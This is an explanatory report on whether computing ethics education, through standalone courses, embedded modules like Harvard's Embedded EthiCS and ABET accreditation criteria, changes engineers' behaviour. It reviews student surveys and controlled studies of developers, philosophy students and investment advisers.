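# Whether teaching ethics in computer science changes how AI engineers behave

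## What computer science students are taught about ethics, and what accreditation requires

Computer ethics is the study of the moral questions that arise when people design, build and use computing systems. The field is nearly as old as computing. Teaching it to computer science students became more urgent in the mid-2010s, when several algorithmic systems failed in public and computer scientists called for more attention to professional responsibility (Dougherty, 2026, *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*). Universities teach it mainly through standalone courses, whose main subject is ethics, and embedded modules, which are short ethics units inside technical courses such as machine learning or databases. Many universities also answer to an accreditation body, an outside organisation that confirms that a degree programme meets published criteria, and those criteria mention ethics.

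Computer science students are taught ethics partly in the hope of influencing what they do at work. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) describes the push for more of this teaching as resting on an assumption that better training leads to more ethical behaviour. That assumption involves four steps: a university teaches a student about ethics, the student comes to notice ethical problems in technical work, the student forms the intention to act on a problem, and the student follows through years later as an employee. Any of the first three steps can happen without the next. An engineer may see that a hiring tool puts older applicants at a disadvantage but regard it as the legal department's business. Another may intend to object but say nothing because the release is only days away.

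Someone who judges work harmful can act by refusing it or reshaping it. Refusing means turning the work down or leaving it, as when a graduate rejects an offer from a company that sells spyware. Reshaping means changing the work from inside, as when an engineer on a face-recognition project persuades the team to measure error rates for different skin tones and postpone the launch until the gap between them closes. A course could prepare students well to reshape harmful work without ever raising the question of refusing it.

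### What the courses cover

*What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (Fiesler, Garrett and Beard, 2020) is the best-known survey of course content. It uses data on 202 courses and from 115 syllabi, which instructors had contributed to an open, uncurated collection. Garrett, Beard and Fiesler (2020) say in a companion study, *More Than “If Time Allows”*, that the collection probably over-represents instructors who are active on social media and comfortable sharing their materials. The sample is large but made up of enthusiasts, so its percentages do not apply to universities in general.

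Weichert, Kim and colleagues summarise the main counts in *‘Do I Have to Take This Class?’* (2025). Computer science departments offered or cross-listed 58% of the courses. Philosophy departments were involved in only 26, although people with philosophy degrees taught 40. More than half of the courses covered each of four subjects: law and policy; privacy and surveillance; philosophy; and inequality, justice and human rights. Among courses devoted to a single subject, artificial intelligence was the most common.

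Abdalla and colleagues report that the usual learning goals were to recognise ethical issues, assess them and make reasoned arguments about them. These goals are mainly about noticing ethical issues, with some practice in judgement, and don't cover what to do when an employer disagrees. Abdalla and colleagues also looked at syllabi from the six universities that most of the job seekers in their survey came from, and only one addressed students as future workers with their own moral responsibilities.

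Abdalla and colleagues write that none of the syllabi in the Fiesler survey dealt with military applications of technology, and they suggest that this could partly explain why their respondents worried so little about military use of their labour. The claim about the syllabi is doubtful, because in the survey's companion study Garrett and colleagues report that many of 31 standalone AI ethics courses, drawn partly from the same 115 syllabi, covered technologies such as autonomous weapons. Those courses could have come from the study's other source, a collection of courses at leading American departments, so the two statements do not strictly contradict each other. But it seems more likely that the survey had no separate category for military uses than that all 115 syllabi left them out.

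The companion study covered 31 standalone AI ethics courses. Bias, including fairness and discrimination, appeared in 87% of them, automation and robots in 71%, law and policy in 55%, and privacy as an explicit topic in 32%. Philosophy or morality in some form appeared in 45%, though only two syllabi named traditional ethical theories such as utilitarianism. The study also covered 20 technical AI courses with some ethics content, where bias, fairness and privacy were by far the most common topics. An earlier search of AI, machine learning and data science courses at twenty top American departments found an ethics-related topic in only 12% of the technical ones, even using a broad definition.

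A syllabus is also limited evidence, because it records what an instructor planned to cover and usually includes little about how the discussion went or how long it lasted. Garrett and colleagues point out that ethics may come up in a course whose syllabus never mentions it. An instructor may also schedule a topic for the last week and run out of time to teach it. Even a collection of syllabi doesn't show how many students had to take the courses or what they remembered a year later.

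### How Harvard puts ethics inside technical courses

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme is the best-known attempt to teach ethics outside a standalone course. The computer scientist Barbara Grosz and colleagues in computer science and philosophy built it after running two popular electives that combined ethics with technical methods. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2019) reports that the pilot reached 14 courses over three semesters, from spring 2017 to spring 2018.

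For each module, the programme assigns to a technical course a teaching assistant who is an advanced doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow in philosophy with a strong background in ethics. The philosopher and the course's professor look for an ethical issue that the course material raises. The philosopher then prepares and leads one or two class meetings on that issue, with short exercises for the students, and designs an assignment and a plan for assessing it. The philosopher, the course's ordinary teaching assistants or the students themselves may do the grading.

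This typically takes about three hours of the professor's time. A philosopher working 14 to 20 hours a week can handle three or four courses a term. Grosz and colleagues found that modules worked best when the professor attended the session and the assignment counted towards the grade, even slightly, because students took both as signs that the material mattered.

In the module for an introductory machine learning course, the philosopher first presents theories of what makes discrimination wrong. Students then discuss whether a hiring procedure is discriminatory. The employer has a sound business rationale for it, but its results correlate with applicants' race, partly because of past injustice against certain groups. Under an anti-classification theory, discrimination is wrong because it sorts people by a protected characteristic such as race, which the employer may never have done. Under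 an anti-subordination theory, it is wrong because it keeps a disadvantaged group disadvantaged, so the procedure could be discriminatory despite its business rationale.

The class then turns to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and to an impossibility result about formal definitions of fairness. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. A tool catches 80% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In group A it flags 50 people, including 10 of the 50 who would not reoffend, which is a false-alarm rate of 20%. In group B it flags 20 people, including 4 of the 80 who would not reoffend, a rate of 5%. The tool is equally accurate for both groups by two reasonable measures, but someone in group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as their counterpart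 in group B. As long as the groups differ in their underlying rates and the tool makes mistakes, no adjustment can equalise all three measures. Someone has to choose which of them matters, and they can't make that choice on accuracy alone.

For the assignment, students design and defend a hiring algorithm that reduces the disparity between groups while producing good outcomes in the labour market. They practise reshaping a system, accepting that it will exist and working to make it fairer. A module on inclusive design, in a human-computer interaction course, comes closer to the pressures of a job. Students play developers who must decide whether to rebuild a company website for people with disabilities, even if that means doing the work in their own time.

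Grosz and colleagues prefer modules to standalone courses mainly because of what they saw in their own classrooms. Even students who had chosen a course on ethics and technology, and who cared about the subject, lost sight of it once they were absorbed in a technical design problem. Grosz and colleagues therefore want students to practise ethical reasoning during technical work, often enough for it to become a habit. Spreading modules across the curriculum also shows students how many areas of computing raise ethical questions, and that their own professors regard ethical reasoning as part of the job. In addition, the department does not need a set of new courses, and professors who feel unqualified to teach ethics have a philosopher to help them.

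The argument is plausible, but in 2019 its central step was still a prediction. Grosz and colleagues concede that no single module will produce an ethically minded designer, but they expect many modules to have a compounding effect. The pilot's evidence was limited to informal comments from professors and short, mostly favourable student surveys, which can indicate interest but not habit. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues raise a more basic objection in their 2021 review of AI ethics syllabi, which Weichert and colleagues discuss. They hold that teaching directed at individual morality does not noticeably change how students do research or build applications, and that attention should go to institutional practices instead. Their review was also based on syllabi, so this claim is more a competing prediction than a finding.

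Dougherty sorted Harvard's ethics modules from spring 2017 to fall 2023 by subfield and found that they covered every major undergraduate area except the theory of computing, meaning automata, computability and complexity. Grosz and colleagues count two courses in theoretical computer science in fall 2018, but Dougherty says modules in algorithms or cryptography courses only come close to covering theory, because they don't address the standard theory material.

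### What ABET requires

ABET is the main accreditor of computing degrees in the United States. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025), which govern reviews in the 2026–2027 cycle, contain two ethics requirements. Under student outcome 4, graduates must be able to recognise their professional responsibilities and make "informed judgments in computing practice based on legal and ethical ...". The curriculum must also cover "local and global impacts of computing solutions on individuals, organizations, and society".

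An older version of the outcome, quoted by Garrett and colleagues, required only an understanding of ethical and social issues. A later version, quoted by Weichert and colleagues, required informed judgments that took account of law and ethics as well as diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The current version still requires informed judgments but omits diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility.

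The criteria "specify topics, but do not prescribe specific courses", so a programme can comply without a standalone ethics course. It might cover the social effects of computing in two weeks of a databases course, set a case on data retention during the final-year project, and mark the answers against a rubric. ABET requires each programme to regularly assess how far students attain the outcomes and to use the results to improve, and these marks could serve as evidence.

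Under the same rules, a programme needs no evidence of how its graduates behave. Student outcomes cover only what students can do by graduation, and outcome 4 concerns an ability to judge, which a student can demonstrate in writing. ABET's "program educational objectives" go further, describing what graduates should attain within a few years of leaving. But each programme writes its own objectives, which need not mention ethics. It must publish them and review them periodically, but does not have to find out whether graduates attained them. Accreditation therefore checks the teaching and part of the noticing in the chain, but not intention or action.

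The general criteria apply to every accredited computing degree, and some subjects have additional criteria. The computer science criteria add no ethics topic, while the data science criteria require "data ethics including legitimate use and algorithmic fairness". ABET is now adding criteria for degrees with artificial intelligence or machine learning in their titles. The October 2025 draft required at least 42 semester credit hours and listed "Ethics and responsible AI" as one of seven fundamental topics. After public comment, ABET's computing commission approved a revised version in July 2026. *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026), published by CSAB, ABET's lead society for computing, lists the topic as "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI". Neither version sets a minimum number of hours for this topic.

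ABET's Computing Area Delegation was due to vote on final approval of the criteria on 6 November 2026. CSAB (2026) expected the delegation to approve them, which would bring them into effect in fall 2027, but the result is unconfirmed.

In July the commission also backed three changes that would apply to every accredited computing programme. One would revise the qualifications expected of the faculty who oversee the curriculum, and does not mention ethics. Another would add "the responsible use of artificial intelligence" to the required topic on techniques, skills and tools. Its place in that list suggests that it concerns how students use AI in their own work at least as much as which AI systems they agree to build. The third would define "professional responsibilities", a phrase that appears in outcome 4 but is not defined in the current criteria. The proposed definition is obligations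 to individuals, organisations, society and the environment, "expressed through established codes of professional ethics and conduct". This would give reviewers something more specific to look for, but they would still be looking for it in the curriculum. CSAB (2026) describes a year of comment on all three changes, with final action in fall 2027.

### How many universities require it

Programmes decide much for themselves, so practice varies. Weichert and colleagues read the published degree requirements of 250 universities in 33 countries. They took the universities from an international ranking of computer science departments and added the remaining American research universities. They counted only standalone courses.

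| Standalone computing ethics course | All (250) | US public (106) | US private (39) | Outside the US (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 33.2% | 45.3% | 25.6% | 23.8% |
| One way to meet a named requirement | 5.6% | 5.7% | 15.4% | 1.9% |
| Elective only | 14.8% | 14.2% | 23.1% | 12.4% |
| Not offered | 46.4% | 34.9% | 35.9% | 61.9% |

More prestigious universities seem less likely to require an ethics course. Among American universities in the top 200, those that required one ranked 120th on average, and those that offered none ranked 65th. A department that taught ethics only through modules embedded in other courses would count as offering none, so the figures understate how many students are taught some ethics.

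Barkhuff and Zegura (2026), in *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science*, counted both forms. In a random sample of 100 American bachelor's programmes, small colleges included, 55% required ethics teaching in some form. The fairest comparison is the earlier study's figure for American universities, which is about 40% when public and private institutions are combined. The samples differ in kind, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much required ethics teaching takes place inside other courses.

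Barkhuff and Zegura also identify ABET accreditation as a major driver of ethics requirements. A survey taken at one point in time cannot establish that accreditation causes these requirements, because departments that already value ethics teaching may be more willing to seek accreditation. Still, we would expect this link if the accreditation criteria had some influence on what universities teach.

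## What surveys of students show about ethics teaching

Instructors usually evaluate an ethics module by surveying the students who took it. In the simplest design, students rate the session afterwards. In a better one, they answer the same questions before and after the module, and the instructor compares the averages. The best classroom designs add a comparison group that answers both surveys without taking the module, because scores can change over a term for other reasons. If scores rise equally in both groups, the module probably made no difference.

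Nearly all of these surveys rely on students' self-reports. Many measure self-efficacy, a person's own rating of how well they could handle a task, such as raising an ethical problem with a manager. Students can also report on two of the steps between teaching and conduct, noticing a problem and intending to act on it, but their answers are only opinions of themselves. To measure noticing directly, an instructor would have to hand out a flawed design and count the problems that students found. The surveys mostly can't measure how students act at work, because few first-year students have had a job in computing.

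### Ratings and complaints at Harvard

After each session in the pilot of Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, students rated their agreement with five statements on a seven-point scale. The pilot's report, *Embedded EthiCS*, gives results for nine of the 14 courses. In every one of those courses, at least 80% of respondents agreed that the session was interesting. The only statement about learning was that the session had helped the student think more clearly about the moral issues, and agreement with it ranged from 60% to 100%. The lowest figure came from an introductory AI course, where 80% found the session interesting and all respondents wanted more ethics in future courses. Every percentage for that course is a multiple of 20, as it would be with five respondents, but the table doesn't give the number of respondents.

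In CS 51, an introductory programming course, 95% of respondents found the session interesting and 98% said it had helped them think more clearly. About five years later, *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?* (Lattman, 2023), an article in the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*, reported that around 50 of nearly 200 enrolled students attended a module in the same course. A survey handed out there would have missed about three quarters of the class, probably the least interested students.

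One student told Lattman that the right answers were usually obvious in advance. Another had liked the first module but found the later ones "funny-bad", thought many of the philosophers knew too little about the technical material, and called the programme "almost just performative". Two others had enjoyed the sessions. Lattman's own complaint is the most relevant to how engineers behave. The lecture was about what makes an engineer responsible for a harm, but Lattman left without knowing what to do if a manager asked for a harmful algorithm, or whether to refuse or quit. The assignment was on a similar question, which was easy to answer with no job at stake. Lattman dashed off an essay saying that an engineer who foresees harm should make a different design choice.

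Some courses did not grade the assignment, although the founders advised grading it. Wang's October 2023 column in the same newspaper, *Beyond Embedding Ethics*, quotes one student who skipped a module because the assignment was ungraded and another who wrote the CS 51 essay but never got a grade for it.

Alison Simmons, the programme's co-director, told Lattman that feedback had been "extremely positive" but that measuring success would take time, because the test would be graduates' work in industry. By that standard, the positive feedback does not show that the programme works. The programme's director told Wang that good modules depend on computer science professors, who have limited time, and that the modular format is largely a way to cover a lot of material with few resources.

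Students' approval of a class is weak evidence that they learned from it. They may enjoy a class and forget it within a week, or dislike it and still remember it years later at work. They also can't easily judge whether their own reasoning has improved. A survey given only after the session can't separate what students learned from the interest they already had. The complaints in the *Crimson* have the same weaknesses and come from only a handful of students, so they don't show that the modules failed.

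### Before-and-after surveys

*Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses* (Horton, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022), a University of Toronto study, used a better design, surveying students twice and including a comparison group. It evaluated two modules on COVID-19 contact tracing in an introductory course for computer science majors. Students had to argue for the viewpoint of an assigned party, such as health professionals or people who put privacy first. According to *Notes on ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*, a reader's summary of the study, 217 students took the modules and 624 students in a different introductory course were the comparison group. Six questions measured interest in ethical issues and confidence in dealing with them, for a maximum total score of 42.

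In the first survey, students with the modules averaged 28.1 and those without averaged 27.9. In the second survey, the averages were 32.4 and 28.2. The final gap of 4.2 points is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student with the modules scored higher than roughly 73% of the comparison group in the second survey.

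That is a large difference for two modules, and the comparison group makes general drift an unlikely explanation. But the researchers did not assign students at random, and the groups differed: 24% of the students with modules were women, compared with 38% of the others, and 6% were the first in their families to attend university, compared with 15%. A more serious problem is that students who have just taken an ethics module can guess which answers their instructors hope to see and may give them, whereas the comparison group had no module to prompt this. Confidence can also rise without skill improving, and a good ethics class might even lower confidence by showing students how hard the problems are.

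The team's next study, *Is More Better When Embedding Ethics in CS Courses?* (Horton, Liu and colleagues, 2023), looked at students who had ethics modules in several courses. Abdalla and colleagues report that the first module again helped students, that further modules in the same term did not raise self-efficacy, and that scores fell between terms but returned to their earlier level after a new module. The Toronto team concludes, in the abstract on the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* page, that a modest number of modules spread over a degree may be enough to sustain positive attitudes.

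The Harvard founders predicted that many modules would have a compounding effect, but in Toronto, later modules returned students' confidence to its earlier level without raising it further. A habit of ethical reasoning should survive a break, so the fall between terms looks more like fading enthusiasm. But students' reasoning could keep improving after their confidence levels off, and these surveys would not measure that.

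A third study, *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?* (Horton, Liu and colleagues, 2024), followed students into work placements. It examined whether they recognised ethical issues there and whether the modules had helped them respond. According to the abstract, the results suggest a positive impact, but the questions need further assessment. Horton was firmer in a University of Toronto article, where he said the team had evidence that students were better able to identify ethical issues in their work.

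The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative* page, which describes the Toronto programme, quotes students on what they did during internships. One added accessibility features at their own expense that the job did not require. Another, a data engineer, recognised that personal data might have been collected unethically and handled it more carefully. Of these evaluations, their accounts come closest to evidence of behaviour. But the programme chose the quotations, and we can't tell from them how many interns did nothing, or whether these two would have acted the same way without the modules.

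*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, 2023) tested whether modules at Northeastern University changed students' beliefs. The modules lasted at most two class sessions. They taught "values analysis", in which students listed the people a technology would affect, including those who would never use it, worked out where those people's interests conflicted, and discussed changes that might reduce the conflict. In an AI course, students did this for self-driving cars, then looked for sources of bias in automated decision tools. In a machine learning course, they tried to design a fair hiring procedure in an online game and considered whether to reject some models on ethical grounds even if their predictions were perfect.

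Kopec and colleagues asked students to rate their agreement with five statements before and after the ethics modules, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). They hoped agreement would rise for three of the statements and fall for the one about the law. The fifth statement was a check because it concerned the student's past, which no module could change. The study had no comparison group. After the team removed unsuitable responses under rules it had registered in advance, 189 of 416 students remained.

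| Statement, shortened | Before | After | Significant change? | Still significant relative to the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at multiple points | 3.87 | 4.21 | Yes | Yes |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 | Yes | No |
| Any design choice the law permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 | Yes | Yes |
| Designers need experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 | No | No |
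| Check: before university, I was sure I wanted to major in computing | 3.63 | 3.71 | Not expected to change | – |

Agreement with the check rose by 0.08 points, the same as agreement that designers should consider moral implications, so some of the increase probably came from noise or from the way people answer surveys. The two statements that failed the stricter test had little room to rise, because more than 60% of students had chosen the strongest answer before the module began. Agreement rose most clearly with the idea that values enter design at many points, which is close to the modules' central claim. Students seem to have accepted that claim, but the survey did not test whether they could find a choice that involved values in their own code.

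After the modules, students also rated what they had gained. They tended to agree that they were better at noticing ethical implications (4.13), more motivated to address concerns in their careers (4.03) and better able to find help with them (3.88). They tended to disagree that the module had made them better programmers (2.58). Kopec and colleagues take this as a sign that students were not simply saying what the researchers wanted to hear. It does show that students weren't agreeing with everything, but an ethics lesson plainly doesn't teach programming, and students who reject that statement may still exaggerate more believable benefits.

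### Comparing people who have and have not taken a course

*Teaching Ethics in Computing* (Brown, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reviews the literature on ethics teaching in education publications from ACM, a professional society for computing. Abdalla and colleagues cite the review to support their point that only a few studies have evaluated or observed students applying their ethics knowledge in real-world situations. More recent research still relies on surveys. For example, Farghally, Seyam and Ellis (2025) examined ethics teaching in three courses by asking students about their self-efficacy and whether ethics belonged in the curriculum.

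The review also found that few evaluations used surveys that had been tested for reliability. Most instructors write questions for their own module, which makes results hard to compare between universities. In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues tested a common set of questions on students and professionals in the United States. They recruited two samples through Prolific, a platform that pays people to answer surveys, and kept the 474 and 464 people who passed attention checks. They used the first sample to group questions that people tended to answer alike, and the second to confirm the groupings. They also compared the roughly 62% of participants who had completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism with those who had not.

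Students who had taken an ethics course scored higher on personal effectiveness (β = .30), which includes feeling able to voice a view on ethical issues in a group project. They also believed more strongly that workplaces have ways to handle ethical concerns and respond to them (system responsiveness, β = .27) and that technology can solve any problem (techno-solutionism, β = .17). They valued ethics training slightly more (β = .11), but did not clearly differ in how much they valued the perspectives of marginalised groups (β = .08).

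β measures the strength of a relationship on a standard scale, here after adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity and whether the person was a student. A β of zero means no relationship, and a β of .30 means that a difference of one standard deviation in the first quantity goes with a difference of .30 standard deviations in the second. Differences between people who took a course and people who didn't are easier to understand in points. On the survey's six-point scale, course-takers scored about 0.7 points higher on personal effectiveness than otherwise similar people, 0.6 higher on system responsiveness and 0.4 higher on techno-solutionism.

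The courses may have produced these differences, or the differences may have existed before the teaching. Someone who already feels able to argue about ethics is more likely to choose an ethics course, and perhaps more likely to remember having taken one. Such self-selection should matter less where a course is compulsory, but the survey recorded only whether people had completed a course, not whether they had to take it. Adjusting for age and gender doesn't remove differences in prior interest.

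Padiyath and colleagues suggest that ethics courses may inadvertently encourage techno-solutionism by presenting ethical problems as technical puzzles with technical solutions. Harvard's hiring assignment, in which students design a fairer algorithm, could leave that impression if nobody asks whether an algorithm should make the decision at all. Another explanation for the techno-solutionism result is that some people tend to agree with any survey statement, which would raise all three scores. But the survey measured the value people placed on technical training in the same way, and course-takers did not value it more than other people did, so this tendency probably isn't the whole explanation.

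Padiyath and colleagues also asked people with industry experience whether they had faced an ethical concern at work and whether they had acted on it. Acting could mean talking to a colleague or manager, refusing to work on a project, or telling people outside the organisation. Among the 132 people in this analysis, having acted was associated with higher personal effectiveness (β = .16) and higher system responsiveness (β = .21). The published table marks both results as significant at the .05 level, but the team had set a stricter threshold of .025, so the evidence may be weaker than the "strong relationship" the paper describes. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because speaking up successfully could make someone more confident.

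Together, the two modest associations do not show that courses lead people to act, because the reported analyses do not test whether course-taking is associated with action. If courses affected action only by raising personal effectiveness, the expected association would be about .05 (.30 multiplied by .16). The true figure could be higher, zero or negative if courses also affect people in other ways. The index also doesn't measure intention. An early version included a statement about promoting ethical practice at work "even if initially met with resistance", but the statement did not fit clearly with either group of questions and is not in the final version.

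The index treats system responsiveness as a form of agency, a person's belief that they can make a difference. This is reasonable, because people have little reason to raise a concern if they expect nobody to listen. But the questions are partly about facts, such as whether workplaces have processes for handling ethical complaints, and more than half of the respondents were undergraduates, many of whom had probably seen little of how companies handle such complaints. People who scored high on system responsiveness also tended to score high on techno-solutionism (a correlation of .44, where 1 is the maximum), which could reflect general optimism. A course that raises this score by teaching students how to use a company's reporting channels has probably helped them, but if it does so by making employers sound more receptive than they are, graduates may spend months trying to change a project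 they would otherwise have refused.

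## What controlled comparisons show about conduct

Some of the student surveys had a comparison group, but they relied on what students said about themselves. A study of conduct needs both a comparison group and a record of what people did. If 10 of 100 graduates who took an ethics course later turn down a project they judge harmful, we can't tell whether the course made a difference until we know how many similar graduates did the same without it. An employer's records of those decisions would also be more trustworthy than the graduates' own accounts.

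There does not seem to be a controlled study of how ethics teaching affects AI engineers' actual conduct. The closest substitute is a study of American investment advisers that used official records of workplace misconduct over many years. The next closest is an experiment that gave software developers relevant dilemmas but recorded only what they said they would do. An experiment on philosophy students' meat purchases is the least comparable, because buying lunch does not involve an employer, but it is the only one of the three in which researchers both arranged the teaching and recorded real behaviour.

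### Software developers and a code of ethics

For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill recruited 63 undergraduates from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was built on the code of ethics of ACM, the professional society, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations, seven of them based on questions that developers had posted in an online forum.

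One scenario resembled a dispute in which an engineer at Waymo, a self-driving car company, took its code home and later left for a competitor. Participants could download data to a personal drive and continue working at home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 84% chose to stay, both in the group that had seen the code of ethics (41 of 49) and in the group that had not (47 of 56). McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any of the 11 scenarios, for students or professionals.

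The study could easily have missed a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the code of ethics shifted answers to an evenly split question by more than 25 percentage points. In one scenario about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the first of the two options, compared with 50% of the others, but even that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

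Another scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less when the software detected an official test. None of the 19 students who later mentioned the scandal had been willing to write the test-evading software. The published counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students were willing, and a gap this large would be unlikely if recognizing the scandal made no difference (p = .013). Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal, and 42 were willing to write the software, including 21 of the 49 who had just seen the code of ethics.

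McNamara and colleagues suggest that news stories might therefore influence developers where a code does not. But nobody assigned students to know about Volkswagen, and those who follow such news may already have been more cautious. They also knew how the story ended, so they could pick the safe answer without being any more willing to resist a manager. In a review of the paper, also titled *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, Anandayuvaraj (2022) notes that the sample was very small.

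Reading a code once is a poor proxy for taking a course, which gives students weeks of cases, arguments and feedback, and usually a grade. The groups in this experiment also differed less than they might have, because the comparison group read that the company valued ethics, and 39 of the professionals already knew that ACM had a code. The result provides little evidence about Harvard's modules, but it matters for ABET's proposal to define professional responsibilities by reference to such codes, because it gives little reason to expect that handing out the code alone would change decisions.

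### Philosophy students and the meat they bought

Researchers outside computing had also found little. In a 2013 review, *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel found only two studies that directly tested whether university ethics teaching affects behaviour, both in a laboratory. In one, 230 business students reported how many words they had found in a puzzle, with money for the top scorers, and threw their sheets away. The researchers retrieved the sheets and found that 16% of students had overstated their scores. Students who had taken a required business ethics course were no less likely to cheat overall. In the other study, students who had taken business ethics inflated their quiz scores less than an earlier cohort, but only when the reports were not anonymous.

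Schwitzgebel also re-analysed records from two universities that invited students to give to charity when they registered for classes. Philosophy majors, who normally take several ethics classes, gave more often than other students, but their rate of giving did not rise as they progressed through their degrees. This pattern would be expected if students who were already more likely to give chose philosophy. A single survey of final-year students would have made philosophy teaching seem effective. Schwitzgebel found no overall effect across the four data sets, but considered them too weak to support a confident conclusion.

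Given that history, Schwitzgebel predicted that a class on the ethics of eating meat would have no detectable effect on what students bought. The philosophers Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, who had taught the subject, predicted that students would buy less meat. The three tested these predictions in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020).

The experiment began with 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half the discussion groups read a ten-page article against eating factory-farmed meat, debated it for 50 minutes and received a link to an optional video with footage from factory farms. The others did the same with an article and a video on charitable giving. The team obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students and looked mainly at purchases of at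 least $4.99, to exclude most snacks and drinks.

Before the class, 52% of these purchases contained meat in both groups. Afterwards the share fell to 45% among students who had studied meat ethics and stayed at 52% among the others. Before rounding, the fall was 6.3 percentage points, or 12% in relative terms. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, but many students seem to have cut down a little, and the effect lasted for at least several weeks.

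Some students had not joined their groups at random, and the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were all vegetarians who had volunteered for the topic. A third of the students in the meat groups also said they had watched all of the video, which left the cause uncertain. In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), 730 students read and discussed the same article, but only about half saw the video. The comparison group was 226 students from outside the courses.

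| Share of purchases of $4.99 or more containing meat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: meat ethics | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| First experiment: charitable giving | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| Follow-up: article, discussion and film | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| Follow-up: article and discussion only | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| Follow-up: students outside the courses | 52.0% | 53.0% |

The fall of 3.2 points without the film could easily be chance. When purchases of every size were counted, the share among students who were not shown the film fell from 29.8% to 25.1%, which was barely significant (p = .047). Schwitzgebel and colleagues conclude that the film is not necessary, which is reasonable but far from certain, because they had receipts for only 113 of their students. The follow-up did settle one doubt about the first experiment, because most of the teaching assistants were not vegetarians this time,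 and their students cut down about as much as the vegetarians' students did.

The receipts also show that opinions predict conduct poorly. In the follow-up, some students agreed that they would eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week for the next month, yet 32% of their larger purchases contained meat, compared with 47% for students who did not agree. The film had no detectable effect on what students said, but it may have had a large effect on what they bought. Attitude gains after embedded modules are therefore a poor guide to the size of any change in behaviour, and attitude surveys could miss a change altogether.

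These experiments establish that an ordinary class can change everyday behaviour, but the topic was favourable. The team chose it partly because many students had unsettled views and could act on a new one at their next meal. In the first experiment, students who had read the case for giving to charity were less likely than the others to say they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries, perhaps because the article put them off. The change in diet may not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, in which economics students heard about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Meat fell from about 58% of their purchases to 54%, then returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year.

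### Investment advisers and a change to their exam

An engineer may face a hard decision many years after graduating, so evidence from working life is more useful than evidence from a single term. *Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) provides such evidence from a natural experiment, in which a change made for other reasons exposes similar people to different teaching. The Series 66 is one of the exams that qualify people as investment advisers in the United States. Until the end of 2009, 80% of the exam covered rules and ethics, and 20% covered technical material such as the theory of capital markets. From 2010 the split was 50–50, after calls for more technical training.

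Kowaleski and colleagues compared advisers who had the same employer, in the same place and in the same year. Comparing everyone who passed before 2010 with everyone who passed later would have mixed the effect of the exam with differences between firms, regions and years. For example, two advisers at one bank's Denver branch in 2014, one who passed in 2009 and one who passed in 2010, would probably have the same managers, sales targets and type of customer, so none of these could explain a difference in their conduct. The team also took account of experience, because people who passed the older exam had usually been advisers for longer. Other differences between the two generations are harder to remove, such as whether they entered the job before or after the financial crisis.

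Advisers who had passed the older exam were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct, but the absolute difference is small because most advisers have clean records. *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least* (Sutherland, 2020) reports that about 8% of American financial representatives and advisers have misconduct on record. If 8 in 100 advisers with the newer exam eventually had such a record, a one-fourth reduction would lower that to 6, so the older exam's extra weight on ethics would have prevented misconduct by 2 advisers in 100. This estimate is rough because the 8% covers people at every stage of their careers and includes representatives who are not advisers. The study's result is also for misconduct in any given year, when both the rate and the absolute difference are smaller.

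The recorded outcome is an imperfect measure of ethics. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, it included customer complaints, dismissals and bankruptcies, some of which may involve no wrongdoing. Advisers who took the older exam might also have had better records because they knew the rules better. To check this, the researchers looked separately at 18,754 incidents of theft, fraud and deceit, which anyone should know are wrong, and found a similar pattern. Knowledge of the rules is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

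The exam had the most effect on the least experienced advisers and little or no effect on those who had already committed misconduct. It also had less effect at firms where misconduct was common. In *Can ethics be taught?*, an article for MIT Sloan, the business school where Sutherland worked, Walsh writes that advisers at such firms were often completely unaffected. This seriously limits what teaching can do, because the public most needs advisers to resist misconduct at firms where it is widespread.

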